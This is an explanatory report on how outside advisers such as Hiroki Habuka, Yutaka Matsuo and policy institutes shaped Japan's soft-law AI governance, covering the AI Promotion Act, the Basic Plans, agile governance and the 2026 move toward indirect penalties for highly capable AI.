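# Outside advisers on Japan's AI rules: Hiroki Habuka, Yutaka Matsuo and the policy institutes

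## How outside experts advise Japan's government on AI

Japan governs artificial intelligence mainly through soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that carry no legal penalty, and through existing statutes in fields such as copyright and personal data. People outside the ministries helped design that approach. Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer and former official at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), is a leading advocate of "agile governance", a model in which government, companies and citizens keep revising both rules and goals as technology changes. Yutaka Matsuo, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, has chaired the government's main panels of outside AI experts since 2023. The Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI) is a public research body attached to METI. The Tokyo Foundation is a private think tank, though such institutes can have close ties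 to the state. The foundation's research director in 2020, Yuichiro Anzai, was also chairing a government council on AI strategy, according to a profile published under its name at the time, the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research (2020).

### What a council can and cannot do

The ministry or office that wants advice convenes a council and picks its members, usually professors, lawyers and company executives. Civil servants act as the secretariat, writing the discussion papers and drafting the report, and the members comment. The report is not binding. Ministers decide what to adopt, the cabinet approves plans and bills, and only the Diet, Japan's parliament, can pass a law.

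The review of the AI law in autumn 2026 is a fair example. A working group of outside experts first met on 28 October. On 11 November the secretariat gave them a draft of the legal changes, and a week later members considered an outline of the group's conclusions by circulating papers instead of meeting. This account comes from Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Outline for AI Act Review Limits Penalties to Ignored Reports and Orders* (2026), an article on a small news site that summarises Cabinet Office documents.

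An adviser can shape a text produced this way by supplying its central concept or by talking officials out of a clause. But a report that names a professor as chair is weak evidence of what the professor wanted. For the original AI law, Cabinet Office officials prepared an outline of the bill in December 2024 for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. This was about two months before the advisory report recommending such a law was final. *Outline of the Bill on Promoting Research, Development and Use of AI-Related Technology* (2025) already contained the basic principles, the national plan and the new headquarters. The dates don't establish whether officials were writing down what the experts had told them over the autumn or the experts were endorsing what officials had already settled.

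### From METI's study group to the Strategic Headquarters

The first of these bodies was a METI study group on governance for "Society 5.0", the government's name for a society that merges digital systems with physical life. The group developed the agile governance model in reports published through 2022.

Generative AI then moved the subject to the centre of government, and in May 2023 Fumio Kishida's cabinet set up the AI Strategy Council. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Council: List of Members* lists eight outsiders, with Matsuo as chair. The others included Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's research arm, the lawyer Atsushi Okada and the president of a cloud-computing company. Ministers also attended, including Sanae Takaichi, then in charge of science policy and now prime minister. A separate AI Strategy Team did the staff work and had no outside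 experts. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Team* lists 14 civil servants from across the ministries under Hideki Murai, an aide to the prime minister.

In summer 2024 the Cabinet Office added the AI Policy Study Group to consider legislation. Matsuo also chaired this group, and his deputy was Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the public body that evaluates AI models. The Cabinet Office's *AI Policy Study Group: List of Members* names 14 members, including a consumer adviser, several lawyers, people from Fujitsu, NTT and the business federation Keidanren, and a director of the Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body.

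The AI law of 2025 created the present structure. The prime minister chairs the top body, the AI Strategic Headquarters, and every other minister is a member. An expert panel under it gives opinions on how the national AI plan is being carried out. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel: List of Members*, from the panel's first meeting, lists 16 members, with Matsuo again as chair. They include all eight members of the AI Strategy Council and five people from the Policy Study Group who had not sat on the council. Only three had served on neither body: a co-founder of the AI company Sakana AI, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and an executive at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY.

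It is unclear whether the government has formally dissolved the AI Strategy Council, but in practice the panel has absorbed its members and its work. The government has therefore consulted much the same people for three years while its policy changed direction twice, so changes in membership do not explain either change well.

Habuka is not on any of the three rosters, and they list no member's affiliation as RIETI or the Tokyo Foundation. Any influence he and the two institutes have comes through publications, personal contacts or the many committees of other ministries.

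By October 2026 the expert panel was expanding into three working groups, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Panel Sketches Japan's "AX" in 2030* (2026). Matsuo is in the six-member group that will choose indicators of whether the national plan works. The seven-member group reviewing the AI law includes George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. The third group deals with work, education and the effects of AI on people. Murakami and ABEJA's Yosuke Okada, still on the main panel, both submitted papers to its 26 October meeting.

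The government has also set up the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council under the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara. Its first meeting, on 22 October, lasted 30 minutes (Akinai, 2026, *AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council Holds First Meeting*). Nine outside experts spoke (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026, *Minutes of the AI Reform Council's First Meeting*), so they had at most about three minutes each on average. Meetings like that are for putting positions on record, and any persuasion happens beforehand.

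### The turn of 2024–25

In early 2024 Japan seemed likely to regulate large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build chatbots and other products. A concept paper from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in February and a white paper from the AI Strategy Team in May both proposed new rules for them. The AI Policy Study Group's interim report, published on 4 February 2025, instead favored existing sector laws and voluntary risk management by companies. It proposed a new statute only to set up a central leadership body and let the government gather information, without sanctions. It also dropped the idea of singling out models by size and recommended that any later rules be based on actual risk.

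Habuka explained the change in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. AI risks are complex, and methods for assessing the safety of advanced models are still limited. Donald Trump had won the American election and repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Europe was reconsidering the burden of its own AI Act. The Liberal Democratic Party had lost its majority in the October 2024 general election, which made any ambitious bill hard to pass.

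Some of these reasons fit the timing better than others. Habuka points out that DeepSeek, the cheap Chinese model that startled the industry in January 2025, cannot explain the report, because the draft was already out for public comment. The repeal of Biden's order is also an unlikely cause, because Trump signed it on 20 January 2025, after Japanese officials had outlined their bill. The two elections came early enough that they could have had an effect.

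There was also a domestic legal argument that predated both votes. In August 2024 Shishido advised the study group to combine hard law (statutes backed by sanctions) with soft law rather than treat them as alternatives. Shishido (2024) argued in *Opinion on "AI Risks" and Institutional Responses* that Japan had so little experience of using AI and dealing with its problems that a general AI act could hardly avoid regulating too much or too little. Rules for particular uses could go into each sector's existing laws. The interim report reached a similar position, which suggests that the turn was more than an imitation of Washington.

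Habuka thought the result reasonable, arguing that AI mostly amplifies risks that existing law already covers, but objected that the study group had deliberated behind closed doors. Habuka wanted an open process with a wider range of participants. The practice continued in 2026, when another expert group began revising the risk section of the AI Guidelines for Business, the non-binding risk-management guidance that METI and the communications ministry first issued in April 2024. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Risk Working Group Moves to a Draft Classification* (2026) noted that the organisers published summaries of the discussion but withheld the secretariat's papers for each of the first three meetings. Outsiders would most want to see those papers, because the secretariat does the drafting.

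### What the AI Promotion Act requires

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of what it requires, it requires of the government, which must:

- draw up a national AI plan and coordinate policy through the Strategic Headquarters
- promote research and shared access to computing power and data
- write guidelines in line with international standards
- train workers and educate the public
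- monitor AI trends and analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights.

Companies' only direct duty is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes this as a duty of reasonable effort, common in Japanese legislation, that no court or regulator can enforce.

Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse harmful cases and respond with guidance, advice and "other necessary measures". There are no fines or binding orders for companies that do not cooperate. Japanese news outlets reported that the government could probably publish a company's name in serious cases, and the Future of Privacy Forum thought this might be enough to deter firms, because reputation matters so much in Japanese business.

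The early evidence gives little support to that view. The working group's outline of November 2026 records that some companies did not cooperate with government surveys under Article 16. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the outline does not identify the companies or the surveys. At least in that document, then, the government did not publicly name companies, the one means of pressure it was supposed to have. Habuka had warned in the CSIS paper about a system in which firms that disclose information are criticized for it while firms that refuse escape scrutiny.

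The Hiroshima AI Process, Japan's main international initiative, is also voluntary. The G7 countries began it under Japan's presidency in 2023, and it produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It may gain some legal weight. In November 2026 the Japanese arm of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the working group to let reports made under the Hiroshima process count towards any reporting duty in the revised law.

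### The Basic Plan and the return of penalties

The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan under the Act on 23 December 2025. The plan aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", starting with the government's own offices, where 180,000 employees are getting access to a generative AI system. On 19 June 2026 the government released a draft revision that put more weight on cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026).

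The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, protested in its *Opinion on the Draft AI Basic Plan* (2026) that the comment period was shorter than a week, and asked for about a month. The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July.

Cyberattacks were one reason for the rewrite. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) also cites the spread of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, and a gap in AI use and private investment between Japan and other growing countries that had widened by 2025. On risk, it commits the government to "responsible agile governance", a phrase that clearly draws on the work of METI's study group. To put this into practice, it calls for a stronger AISI that tests frontier models for threats to national security, AI-assisted searches for weak points in critical government systems, faster investigations under Article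 16, and a continuing review of the AI Promotion Act. Takaichi had promised that review at the Strategic Headquarters on 10 July.

The review has moved quickly towards binding law. The November outline would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. It covers systems that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and systems that might cause grave disruption by behaving unexpectedly. The state could issue recommendations and orders. Penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a company would be punished for refusing to report or obey, not for developing a model or for the safety lapse itself. The law would apply to foreign providers once their services reached a certain level of use in Japan.

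On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines, which ministers intend to submit to the Diet, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen (about $628,000) and the maximum prison term at one year. The outline of 18 November gave no amounts, so these figures need to be checked against the bill itself.

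Despite the penalties, this is a limited reversal. The outline still holds that regulating AI development or use as such would be inappropriate, and it leaves most risks to existing laws and guidelines. But the government has revived part of what it dropped in 2025, a special regime for the most powerful models. Whether a model is covered now depends on its capability and its use in Japan, though the outline does not set the capability threshold.

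Six companies also gave their views, on 11 November. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a model's release, and SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted protection for trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign services. The outline a week later provided for trade secrets, foreign providers and consistency with other countries' rules. The secretariat had already decided to propose binding duties, since it presented its own draft, with penalties, at the meeting where the companies spoke. The companies may still have influenced the details.

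## Hiroki Habuka and agile governance

Habuka helped write the theory behind Japan's approach while he was a civil servant, but he sits on none of the government's central AI panels.

### From METI to the AI Governance Association

Habuka studied law at the University of Tokyo and Stanford. According to his CSIS profile, he worked at the World Trade Organization, Japan's Financial Services Agency, two law firms and METI, where he was deputy director for global digital governance. He is now a research professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Law, a non-resident fellow at CSIS and chief executive of the company Smart Governance. He also advises leading companies on digital governance, according to his World Economic Forum profile.

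He is also one of three representative directors of the AI Governance Association, an industry body, although CSIS calls him "the representative director". Slides that the association presented in December 2025 list the other two as Kojin Oshiba, co-founder of the AI security company Robust Intelligence, and Masashi Namatame of the insurer Tokio Marine. The association had 126 member companies in November 2025, and it submits policy proposals to the government. Habuka therefore has a stake in how strictly Japan regulates AI, although the core of his argument dates from his years at METI.

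His own writings need separating from METI's. The ministry's study group on Society 5.0 issued *Governance Innovation* in 2020, a second version in 2021 that introduced the two cycles described below, and *Agile Governance Update* in January 2022. METI's 2022 report lists Habuka as lead author, but as part of the secretariat. He worked under a 37-member group led by the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa, with Shishido as vice-chair and Matsuo as a member. Nobody outside the group can tell which proposals were Habuka's. The texts under his own name include five papers for CSIS since February 2023, one with David Socol de la Osa, and a book, *Introduction to AI Governance*. The law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto also lists magazine articles among his publications.

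### The two cycles

The study group complained that regulators divide the economy into industries, set detailed rules of conduct for each and punish breaches. Digital services change faster than such rules and cross the boundaries between industries. An app that combines trains, buses and taxis, for example, also involves payments, radio communication and personal data. When several automated systems interact, it can be hard to tell who caused an accident. Companies also know far more about their products than officials do. The group did not trust the market to make up for these weaknesses in regulation, because customers often can't see how a company processes their data.

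Its alternative has five steps:

1. Analyse the conditions and risks, including who stands to gain or lose.
2. Set goals, and strike a balance where they conflict, as privacy and better data analysis often do.
3. Design a system to reach the goals, combining technology, rules and organisation.
4. Run the system, tell outsiders how it works and give people it harms a way to complain.
5. Evaluate whether it is meeting the goals.

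The inner cycle repeats steps 3 to 5. This is the "plan, do, check, act" cycle of ordinary quality management. The outer cycle goes back to steps 1 and 2. Habuka says the inner cycle is not enough because conditions, risks and goals keep changing in a digital society.

For example, a bank might use AI to screen loan applications. In the inner cycle, the bank finds that its model wrongly rejects more people than planned, and retrains it. Then applicants start using AI agents to fill in their forms. The model may still hit its accuracy target, but in the outer cycle the bank has to ask whether the forms still reveal what it wants to know.

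The group expected constitutional values to change slowly, and it accepted that very dangerous facilities such as nuclear power plants may need detailed rules. The government at first adopted only a narrow version of agile governance. Its digital reform principles of December 2021 used the term to mean regulation that focuses on results and stays open to revision. The AI Guidelines for Business later adopted the double cycle, in which staff manage the risks of each AI system and executives review the company's rules and organisation.

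There is some evidence on whether companies do this from September 2025, when 37 members of the AI Governance Association rated their own practices. They had made good progress in writing rules and assigning responsibility, but less in updating those rules as technology changed and managing risks continuously, which are the practices that make the model "agile". One company admitted that it assessed risks only before a system went live. These firms cared enough about AI governance to join an association for it and answer a survey, so the average Japanese company is probably further behind.

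### New roles for companies, officials and citizens

Habuka describes the change as a shift from vertical to horizontal governance. In the vertical model, the government makes and enforces rules, and everyone else obeys. Under agile governance, companies become "rule-makers" that state their own goals, help write and monitor the rules, and explain their conduct to the public.

Under agile governance, the government becomes a facilitator. It still sets the level of safety or privacy that companies must reach but mostly lets them choose how to reach it, an approach called goal-based regulation. It also brings the parties together, rewards companies that monitor themselves well and builds shared infrastructure such as digital identity systems.

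The weakest part of the model is its reliance on citizens to judge the results and press for changes. METI's study group conceded that public comments had not had enough effect on administration. Its remedies included open government data and Decidim, an online participation platform that the city of Kakogawa introduced in 2020. The group consisted mainly of professors, lawyers and executives, with nobody listed from a consumer organisation. The model gives companies the central role because they hold the most information, which also makes it hard for anyone else to check on them.

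### Strict liability and deferred prosecution

In its 2022 report on agile governance, the study group proposed strict liability for products with very uncertain risks. A company would be liable for harm whether or not it was at fault, and it could face criminal penalties as well as damages. For these products, strict liability would replace the existing system, in which penalties mostly depend on whether a company broke a specific duty. Under that system, a company's safest course is to follow the letter of the rules and do nothing more, even if it knows a cheap way to prevent accidents.

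On its own, that rule could discourage companies from offering useful products, since they would be held responsible even for accidents nobody could have predicted. The group therefore added a system similar to a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on charges as long as a company keeps certain promises.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The operator gives investigators its data, which show that the robot turned a blind corner too fast. The operator had identified this risk before launch. The operator pays compensation and the case closes without anyone having to prove carelessness.

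The prospect of paying for an accident should affect what the operator does beforehand. If one delivery in 100,000 injures someone, at an average cost of 5 million yen, injuries cost an average of 50 yen per delivery. A sensor that halves the risk saves 25 yen per delivery, so it is worth fitting if it costs 20 yen. If liability depends only on whether the operator followed the rules, and the rules don't mention the sensor, the operator has much less reason to buy it.

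Now suppose the robot crossed on red because another company had changed the format of its traffic-light data, and the two systems interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. If the operator provides information, helps the investigation and promises improvements, prosecutors defer the case. The operator does not have to pay compensation, and the pedestrian draws on a public fund. In the outer cycle, an expert committee studies the accident and the government revises its certification criteria. The failure is then a known risk for every operator, and the next one to suffer it has to pay compensation.

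In the third case, the operator withholds its data. Prosecutors bring charges and seek a substantial fine, and the robot can lose its certification. An operator that promises improvements but never makes them faces the same treatment.

The line between the first two cases is unclear. METI's text refers to "foreseeable" risks, but its flowchart sorts accidents by whether they fell within the "foreseen" scope. If only the risks a company wrote down count, the company benefits from looking less carefully. If the test is what a competent company would have noticed, investigators must ask whether the company was at fault, which strict liability was supposed to avoid. The study group did not say who would decide.

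The scheme is still a proposal, but the situation it addresses is getting closer. On 29 June 2026 Takaichi promised clearer road rules for walking robots because existing rules restrict trials on pavements, according to the Prime Minister's Office record of the meeting. The government also planned to settle by October who is responsible for robot accidents and how victims get relief, iNews24 reported in *Japan to Ease Rules on AI in Lawyers' and Tax Accountants' Work* (2026), citing the Yomiuri newspaper. A government panel began discussing AI liability in November.

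### The case for relying on existing laws

Habuka defends Japan's policy by arguing that AI mostly amplifies existing risks, because models draw statistical inferences from large amounts of data. Lenders could discriminate and companies could leak personal data long before machine learning. He therefore favours clarifying or amending the laws that already deal with each problem. In the March 2025 interview *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (CSIS), he said Japan had already done this for self-driving cars, medical devices and credit assessment.

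Copyright is another example. In 2018 the Diet amended the Copyright Act so that developers could train AI on protected works without permission, as long as the purpose was not for people to enjoy the works and the training did not unfairly harm the copyright holder. (Habuka gave the right year in the interview but wrote 2016 in a CSIS report published that October.) The amendment does not protect everything a trained model produces. Habuka thought a character closely resembling Mickey Mouse could still infringe copyright.

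He also argues that Japanese companies follow official guidance closely, dislike going to court and hesitate to adopt a technology without an agreed framework. He therefore thinks a strict new law might make them too cautious, while good guidance could speed up adoption. The claim that companies follow guidance closely looks less certain because some failed to cooperate with government surveys under the AI Promotion Act. The AI Governance Association's slides cite a 2025 white paper from the communications ministry in which 55.2% of Japanese companies used generative AI for some of their work, compared with 90.6% in the United States and 95.8% in China. These figures fit Habuka's view that Japanese companies are hesitant, but Japan had been issuing guidance for years by then, so guidance alone has not fixed the problem.

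The larger difficulty is that existing law may apply to the wrong person. The law can already punish someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. But there may be no law that requires the model's developer to test for this danger beforehand, so a familiar kind of risk can still need a new rule.

Habuka knew that the AI Policy Study Group's interim report had listed weapons and computer viruses as national security risks, and he expected the Basic Plan to deal with them. He described the 2024 proposals to regulate powerful models as an exception to a policy that had been steady since about 2016, and thought foreign examples had probably inspired them. That reading has held up poorly, since the government outlined binding duties for highly capable AI in November 2026, as *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reported. His broader position has held up better,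 because the government still wants sector laws and guidelines to handle most uses of AI.

### Removing rules that require a human

Since 2021 the Japanese government has also been revising "analog regulations", the many old rules that required a person to inspect something by eye, check it at fixed intervals or be present on site. The revisions are meant to let companies use sensors, data and AI to comply instead. Habuka reported in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (CSIS, 2025) that the government had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 provisions on its list, or about 98%, by the end of May 2025.

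Habuka considered such rules almost entirely gone. The revised rules allow an AI system to take a person's place, but he saw that they don't specify which systems are good enough. They also leave unclear who is liable if the system malfunctions and the company breaks the law as a result. He expected businesses to hold back until they had answers.

Bridge inspection shows the problem. A rule that an engineer must look at a bridge every year doesn't specify what share of the cracks the engineer has to find. The method stood in for a safety standard. Nobody had written down the goal that goal-based regulation needs, so once the government drops the method, the owner of an inspection drone has no target to meet.

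Habuka proposed that the government specify the level of risk each law tolerates, and then develop ways to test whether an AI system stays within it. He looked to the AI Safety Institute for the tests. The institute had made an evaluation framework one of its strategic goals in July 2025, with a focus on healthcare and robotics.

In June 2026 Takaichi announced a fundamental review of rules and practices across all ministries, based on the assumption that AI is available. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Kihara used the October council meeting to ask for a set of reform principles by the end of the year and to tell ministers to recheck the earlier work on analog regulations. That work was 98% complete, so the order to recheck it suggests that amending the text of a rule had not always made AI usable in practice.

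The government intends to review more than 16,000 laws and rules, Ziegler reported on 5 December in *Japan Plans Sweeping Legal Reforms for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is about twice as many as on the earlier list, though the two counts may not use the same unit. A separate body, the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, is looking at robotaxis and at AI in licensed professions such as law. It plans to report around May 2027, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Regulatory Reform Council Begins Work in Five Groups* (2026).

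### Compatible rules instead of identical ones

In the October 2025 report, Habuka compared Japan's AI policy with those of the United States and the European Union. He found that all three treat AI as a national priority, want their own governments to use it, fund research on testing it and work closely with industry.

Japan and the United States also share a preference for rules set by sector and use, but Habuka saw a difference in their aims. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 seeks technological dominance and calls for the AI that the government buys to pursue "objective truth", which in practice includes removing references to diversity and climate change from a federal risk framework. Habuka called this an export of the current administration's values. By his account, Japan wants systems that people trust and does not try to exclude particular political views from AI output.

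Japan and the EU differ mainly in what triggers enforcement. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight, and authorities can act against a provider that skips these steps. Japan recommends many of the same steps in its AI Guidelines for Business, but generally waits for a harmful outcome before enforcing the law. Waiting is reasonable for a faulty credit model, where a court can order compensation, but much less reassuring when the harm would be irreversible.

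The AI Act also places extra duties on systems that score job applicants or infer emotions, which Japan leaves to labour and financial law. Habuka attributes the difference to culture. He says Europeans regard AI strictly as a tool, whereas the Japanese more readily accept it as something that exists alongside people. In the interview he mentioned friendly robots in manga and the belief that trees and stones have spirits, but he offered no survey or other data. A shrinking workforce, which he also mentioned, would explain Japan's enthusiasm for AI just as well.

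Habuka concludes that countries can have different AI laws as long as their rules fit together, so that a company can use similar risk assessments and reports in several places. He points to the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 agreed on 12 guiding principles and 11 elements of a code of conduct, and to the reporting framework that the OECD launched for it in February 2025. By March 2025, more than 50 countries and regions had expressed support for the process, but it is voluntary, so supporting it commits governments to little. A harder test would be whether regulators accept a report made for the Hiroshima process in place of one that their own law requires.

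### Habuka's criticisms of the government

Habuka's complaint about the closed meetings of the AI Policy Study Group follows from his theory, since citizens and smaller companies can't help revise rules they never see being drafted. In the CSIS paper of February 2025 he asked for open discussions with people from many fields and a steady supply of legal clarifications, testing guidance and model contracts. He was thinking especially of start-ups, which often can't afford their own safety staff.

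Habuka wanted officials to handle information from companies more discreetly. He proposed that they use their requests to collect good practice and limit who sees sensitive material. Otherwise, he warned, companies that cooperated would find that "no good deed goes unpunished". But the public can't judge a company's safety work from information that only officials see.

METI's 2022 scheme threatened to prosecute companies that refused to cooperate. The AI Promotion Act kept agile governance's flexible guidance but left out this threat. Habuka nevertheless found the plan for a law without sanctions reasonable, and counted on careful handling of information to win companies' cooperation. The indirect penalties in the government's November 2026 outline involve no strict liability, but on cooperation they are closer to the 2022 scheme than to the law Habuka defended.

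## Yutaka Matsuo and the Japan Deep Learning Association

Habuka's main subject is how governments should write rules for AI. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the panel that advises on those rules, but he has spoken publicly more about how Japan can catch up in AI.

### Matsuo's career and government posts

Matsuo received his doctorate in engineering from the University of Tokyo in 2002, worked at a national research institute, and returned to the university in 2007. He has been a full professor there since 2019. The CV in his April 2025 slides, which the communications ministry published, also lists him as president of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) since 2017 and an outside director of the technology investor SoftBank Group since 2019.

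Matsuo already sat on government councils on digital markets and on Kishida's "new capitalism" programme when the AI Strategy Council started on 11 May 2023. The AI Policy Study Group followed on 2 August 2024, according to a newsletter by the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka, now a member of the expert panel. The panel elected Matsuo chair at its first meeting, on 19 September 2025. He is also an ordinary member of the communications ministry's AI Network Society council.

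Under the panel's operating rules, the chair calls the meetings, decides which outsiders may speak and prepares the minutes for those present to check. The meetings are closed, but the minutes and handouts are normally public unless the chair withholds them.

As chair, Matsuo also had the last word among the outside experts on the draft of the second Basic Plan, although the cabinet still had to approve the plan. The panel discussed the draft on 26 June 2026, three days after a public consultation that drew about 9,000 comments. Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had posted many of them. According to the minutes, the members left the final handling of the draft to Matsuo.

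Matsuo's recorded remarks as chair are short, and it is hard to separate his views from the government's. In September 2025 he said that Japan could compete with the world with the right strategy and the time had come for a "counter-offensive". The minister, Minoru Kiuchi, had used the same word when opening the meeting, and two company executives had also used it. In June 2026 Matsuo announced the working group on AI law, citing growing risks from AI and cyberattacks. The group later proposed penalties, but the June minutes record no opinion from Matsuo about them.

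### Matsuo's position in April 2024

Matsuo spoke more freely at a roundtable that the Japan Economic Foundation held on 4 April 2024 and published in its magazine, *Japan SPOTLIGHT*. The other guests were Murakami and Chizuru Suga, a METI official in charge of digital policy. The moderator began with the "technological singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Matsuo thought this was the wrong place to start, because companies could already become more productive with existing generative AI and the priority was to make sure they did. He expected AI to spread through society over the next five to twenty years, with several more big breakthroughs.

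Asked about risks, he named two technical problems on which he wanted research and development: making it clearer what data a model learns from, and building guardrails against dangerous or discriminatory output. Research suits the guardrail problem better, because nobody knows how to make a guardrail that always works. Developers generally know where they got their training data, so whether outsiders find out depends largely on whether developers are willing or obliged to tell them.

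On regulation, Matsuo placed Japan and the United Kingdom between the EU, which has strong rules, and the United States, which focuses on innovation. He thought this gave Japan a good chance to make its presence felt. He also said that every country's AI policy is partly for political show, and that Japan should think about what would really work for the economy.

Matsuo's priorities showed in his paper on the potential of generative AI in industry, which he wrote for the AI Strategy Council's meeting on 22 May 2024. The agenda for the 40-minute meeting included a government paper on possible AI rules.

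Arisa Ema told the expert panel in September 2025 that Japan had earned trust abroad by mediating between the American and European approaches. She wanted the government to add the word "trustworthy" to its slogan about being the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and to write individual dignity into the Basic Plan. Matsuo's 2024 argument for a middle ground relied much more on economic results.

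### Best moves and an opening

Matsuo said that most of the digital products Japanese people use come from abroad and that Japan is "completely behind" in the field. He argued that a country that is behind can't build its next advantage from present strength, as the leaders can, so it should keep making the best available moves and wait for an opportunity. For Japan, those moves included adding computing power, keeping many developers at work on AI and getting businesses to use it. His example of a possible opening was a change of administration in the United States.

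This advice is sensible, since a country with no engineers or computers could not exploit an opening if one came. But it is hard to test, because a government can describe almost any programme as its best move and can always explain a lack of results by saying that the opening hasn't come yet.

The American administration changed in January 2025. That September, Masaya Mori of Hakuhodo DY told the panel that private AI investment was about ten times as high in China as in Japan, and about a hundred times as high in the United States. The second Basic Plan acknowledged that the gap with other growing countries had widened. The one opening Matsuo named did not quickly help Japan catch up. The gap might have grown even more without the policies he praised, so this does not prove that Japan chose badly.

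By June 2025 Matsuo was presenting the lag as an advantage. At the last AI Strategy Council meeting before the new panel took over, he said Japan had plenty of room to grow because it had digitised so little. He mentioned better medical care, less work for medical staff, more efficient government offices and smarter robots. He also wanted universities, technical colleges and start-ups to strengthen Japan's ability to develop AI, so that it could eliminate its "digital deficit", the gap between what it pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from selling its own abroad.

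In June 2026 the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, cited a projection of more than 100 trillion yen in public and private investment in AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040. Yoshihiro Kawahara, another University of Tokyo professor on the panel, doubted that even the government's large budget could do more than seed new projects, since a single company abroad might spend trillions of yen over ten years on something like self-driving cars. He wanted the government to check which earlier projects were growing before it chose new ones, and whether successful trials had changed how businesses made money.

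The advice about best moves lacked a test like Kawahara's. Matsuo seems to have seen the need for something similar, since he said at the same meeting that a working group would spend the summer on ways to show how AI adoption was progressing.

### Why nobody approves the project

At the roundtable, Matsuo described how legal uncertainty stops a project inside a Japanese company. In his example, a company has trained a language model on data that included personal information. Its engineers have tried to remove the information, but some may remain. If the model itself counts as personal information, the company must handle it under the privacy law. The legal experts can say only that it might count, and Matsuo said that "in the end, nothing can be done."

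For example, suppose a project would earn the company 100 million yen, with a 1% chance of a legal dispute costing 1 billion. The expected legal cost is 10 million yen, so the company should go ahead. But the manager who has to sign will get only a little credit if the project succeeds, and if there is a dispute, everyone will remember who approved it despite the lawyers' warning. Reducing the risk of a dispute to 0.1% barely helps, because the lawyers still can't rule one out.

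Matsuo gave a second example, with even less risk. Some people around him were discussing whether a company that trained AI on cloud servers in Singapore might come under Singapore's copyright law. He thought there was almost no danger of this, but even hearing about it made things harder for the person in charge.

He proposed that the government help set precedents and have legal experts comment on them publicly. The next manager could then point to an earlier project, perhaps one run by the state, and to an expert's statement that the decision was acceptable. This reduces the manager's personal risk in approving a project without changing the law, and it is quicker than legislation. One member of the AI Strategy Council, whom the minutes do not name, warned in June 2025 that a privacy amendment could take years to come into force, by which time the discussion behind it would be out of date.

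But an expert's comment does not bind a court, and the people whose data is in the model still bear the risk if the expert is wrong. Matsuo wanted to relieve individual employees of responsibility but did not explain who should take it on instead. The company is the obvious candidate, since it earns the profit and can pay compensation.

The government has since done some of what he asked. In April 2026 it issued a guide to how existing civil liability law applies to AI use. Two months later, Fukuoka told the panel that both the guide and the AI Guidelines for Business had left AI agents largely for future work. He said that uncertainty over responsibility was holding Japanese companies back from using agents.

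Changes to privacy law are also under way. The draft Basic Plan of June 2026 referred to a bill that would let companies pass personal data to others without consent if it was used only for AI development that counts as producing statistics. Companies that broke the conditions could face financial penalties. The bill would make training data easier to obtain, but whether a finished model is personal information is a separate question. The Japan Association of New Economy complained that the conditions for the exemption and the scope of the penalties were unclear, and feared that businesses would hold back as a result. A manager who had to approve a project under the exemption would be in much the same position as the one Matsuo described.

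### JDLA's courses, guidance and study groups

JDLA's members include academics, companies that build their business on deep learning (the technique behind most current AI), and larger firms that support the association. It is best known for two exams. The G test covers the basics of AI, including law and ethics, for people who plan or manage projects. The E certification is for engineers, who must first complete a JDLA-accredited course.

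In 2023 JDLA published a template for company rules on generative AI, which covers matters such as what staff may enter into a chatbot and what to check before using its output. When a company adopts such rules, its employees don't each have to guess what to do. Matsuo later proposed the same remedy to the government on a larger scale.

The association also runs study groups. One on AI governance began in July 2020 and heard from two specialists in international standards that November. According to JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #5* (2021), the standards bodies were considering each company's responsibility separately, whereas the study group also wanted to include auditors and insurers. Participants thought insurers might one day use AI standards when assessing accidents. They regarded guidelines as a benchmark that a company could depart from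 if it explained why, and they wanted AI governance to include both hard and soft law. They also discussed some American standards officials' view that it was too early to write standards because the technology would soon make them irrelevant.

In February 2022 the group turned to agile governance, with Noriyuki Yanagawa of METI's study group as a speaker. According to JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #6* (2022), he argued that lawmakers should make up for their lack of information by drawing on private-sector guidelines. He also warned that if one company's rules became the basis for law, that company could gain a monopoly.

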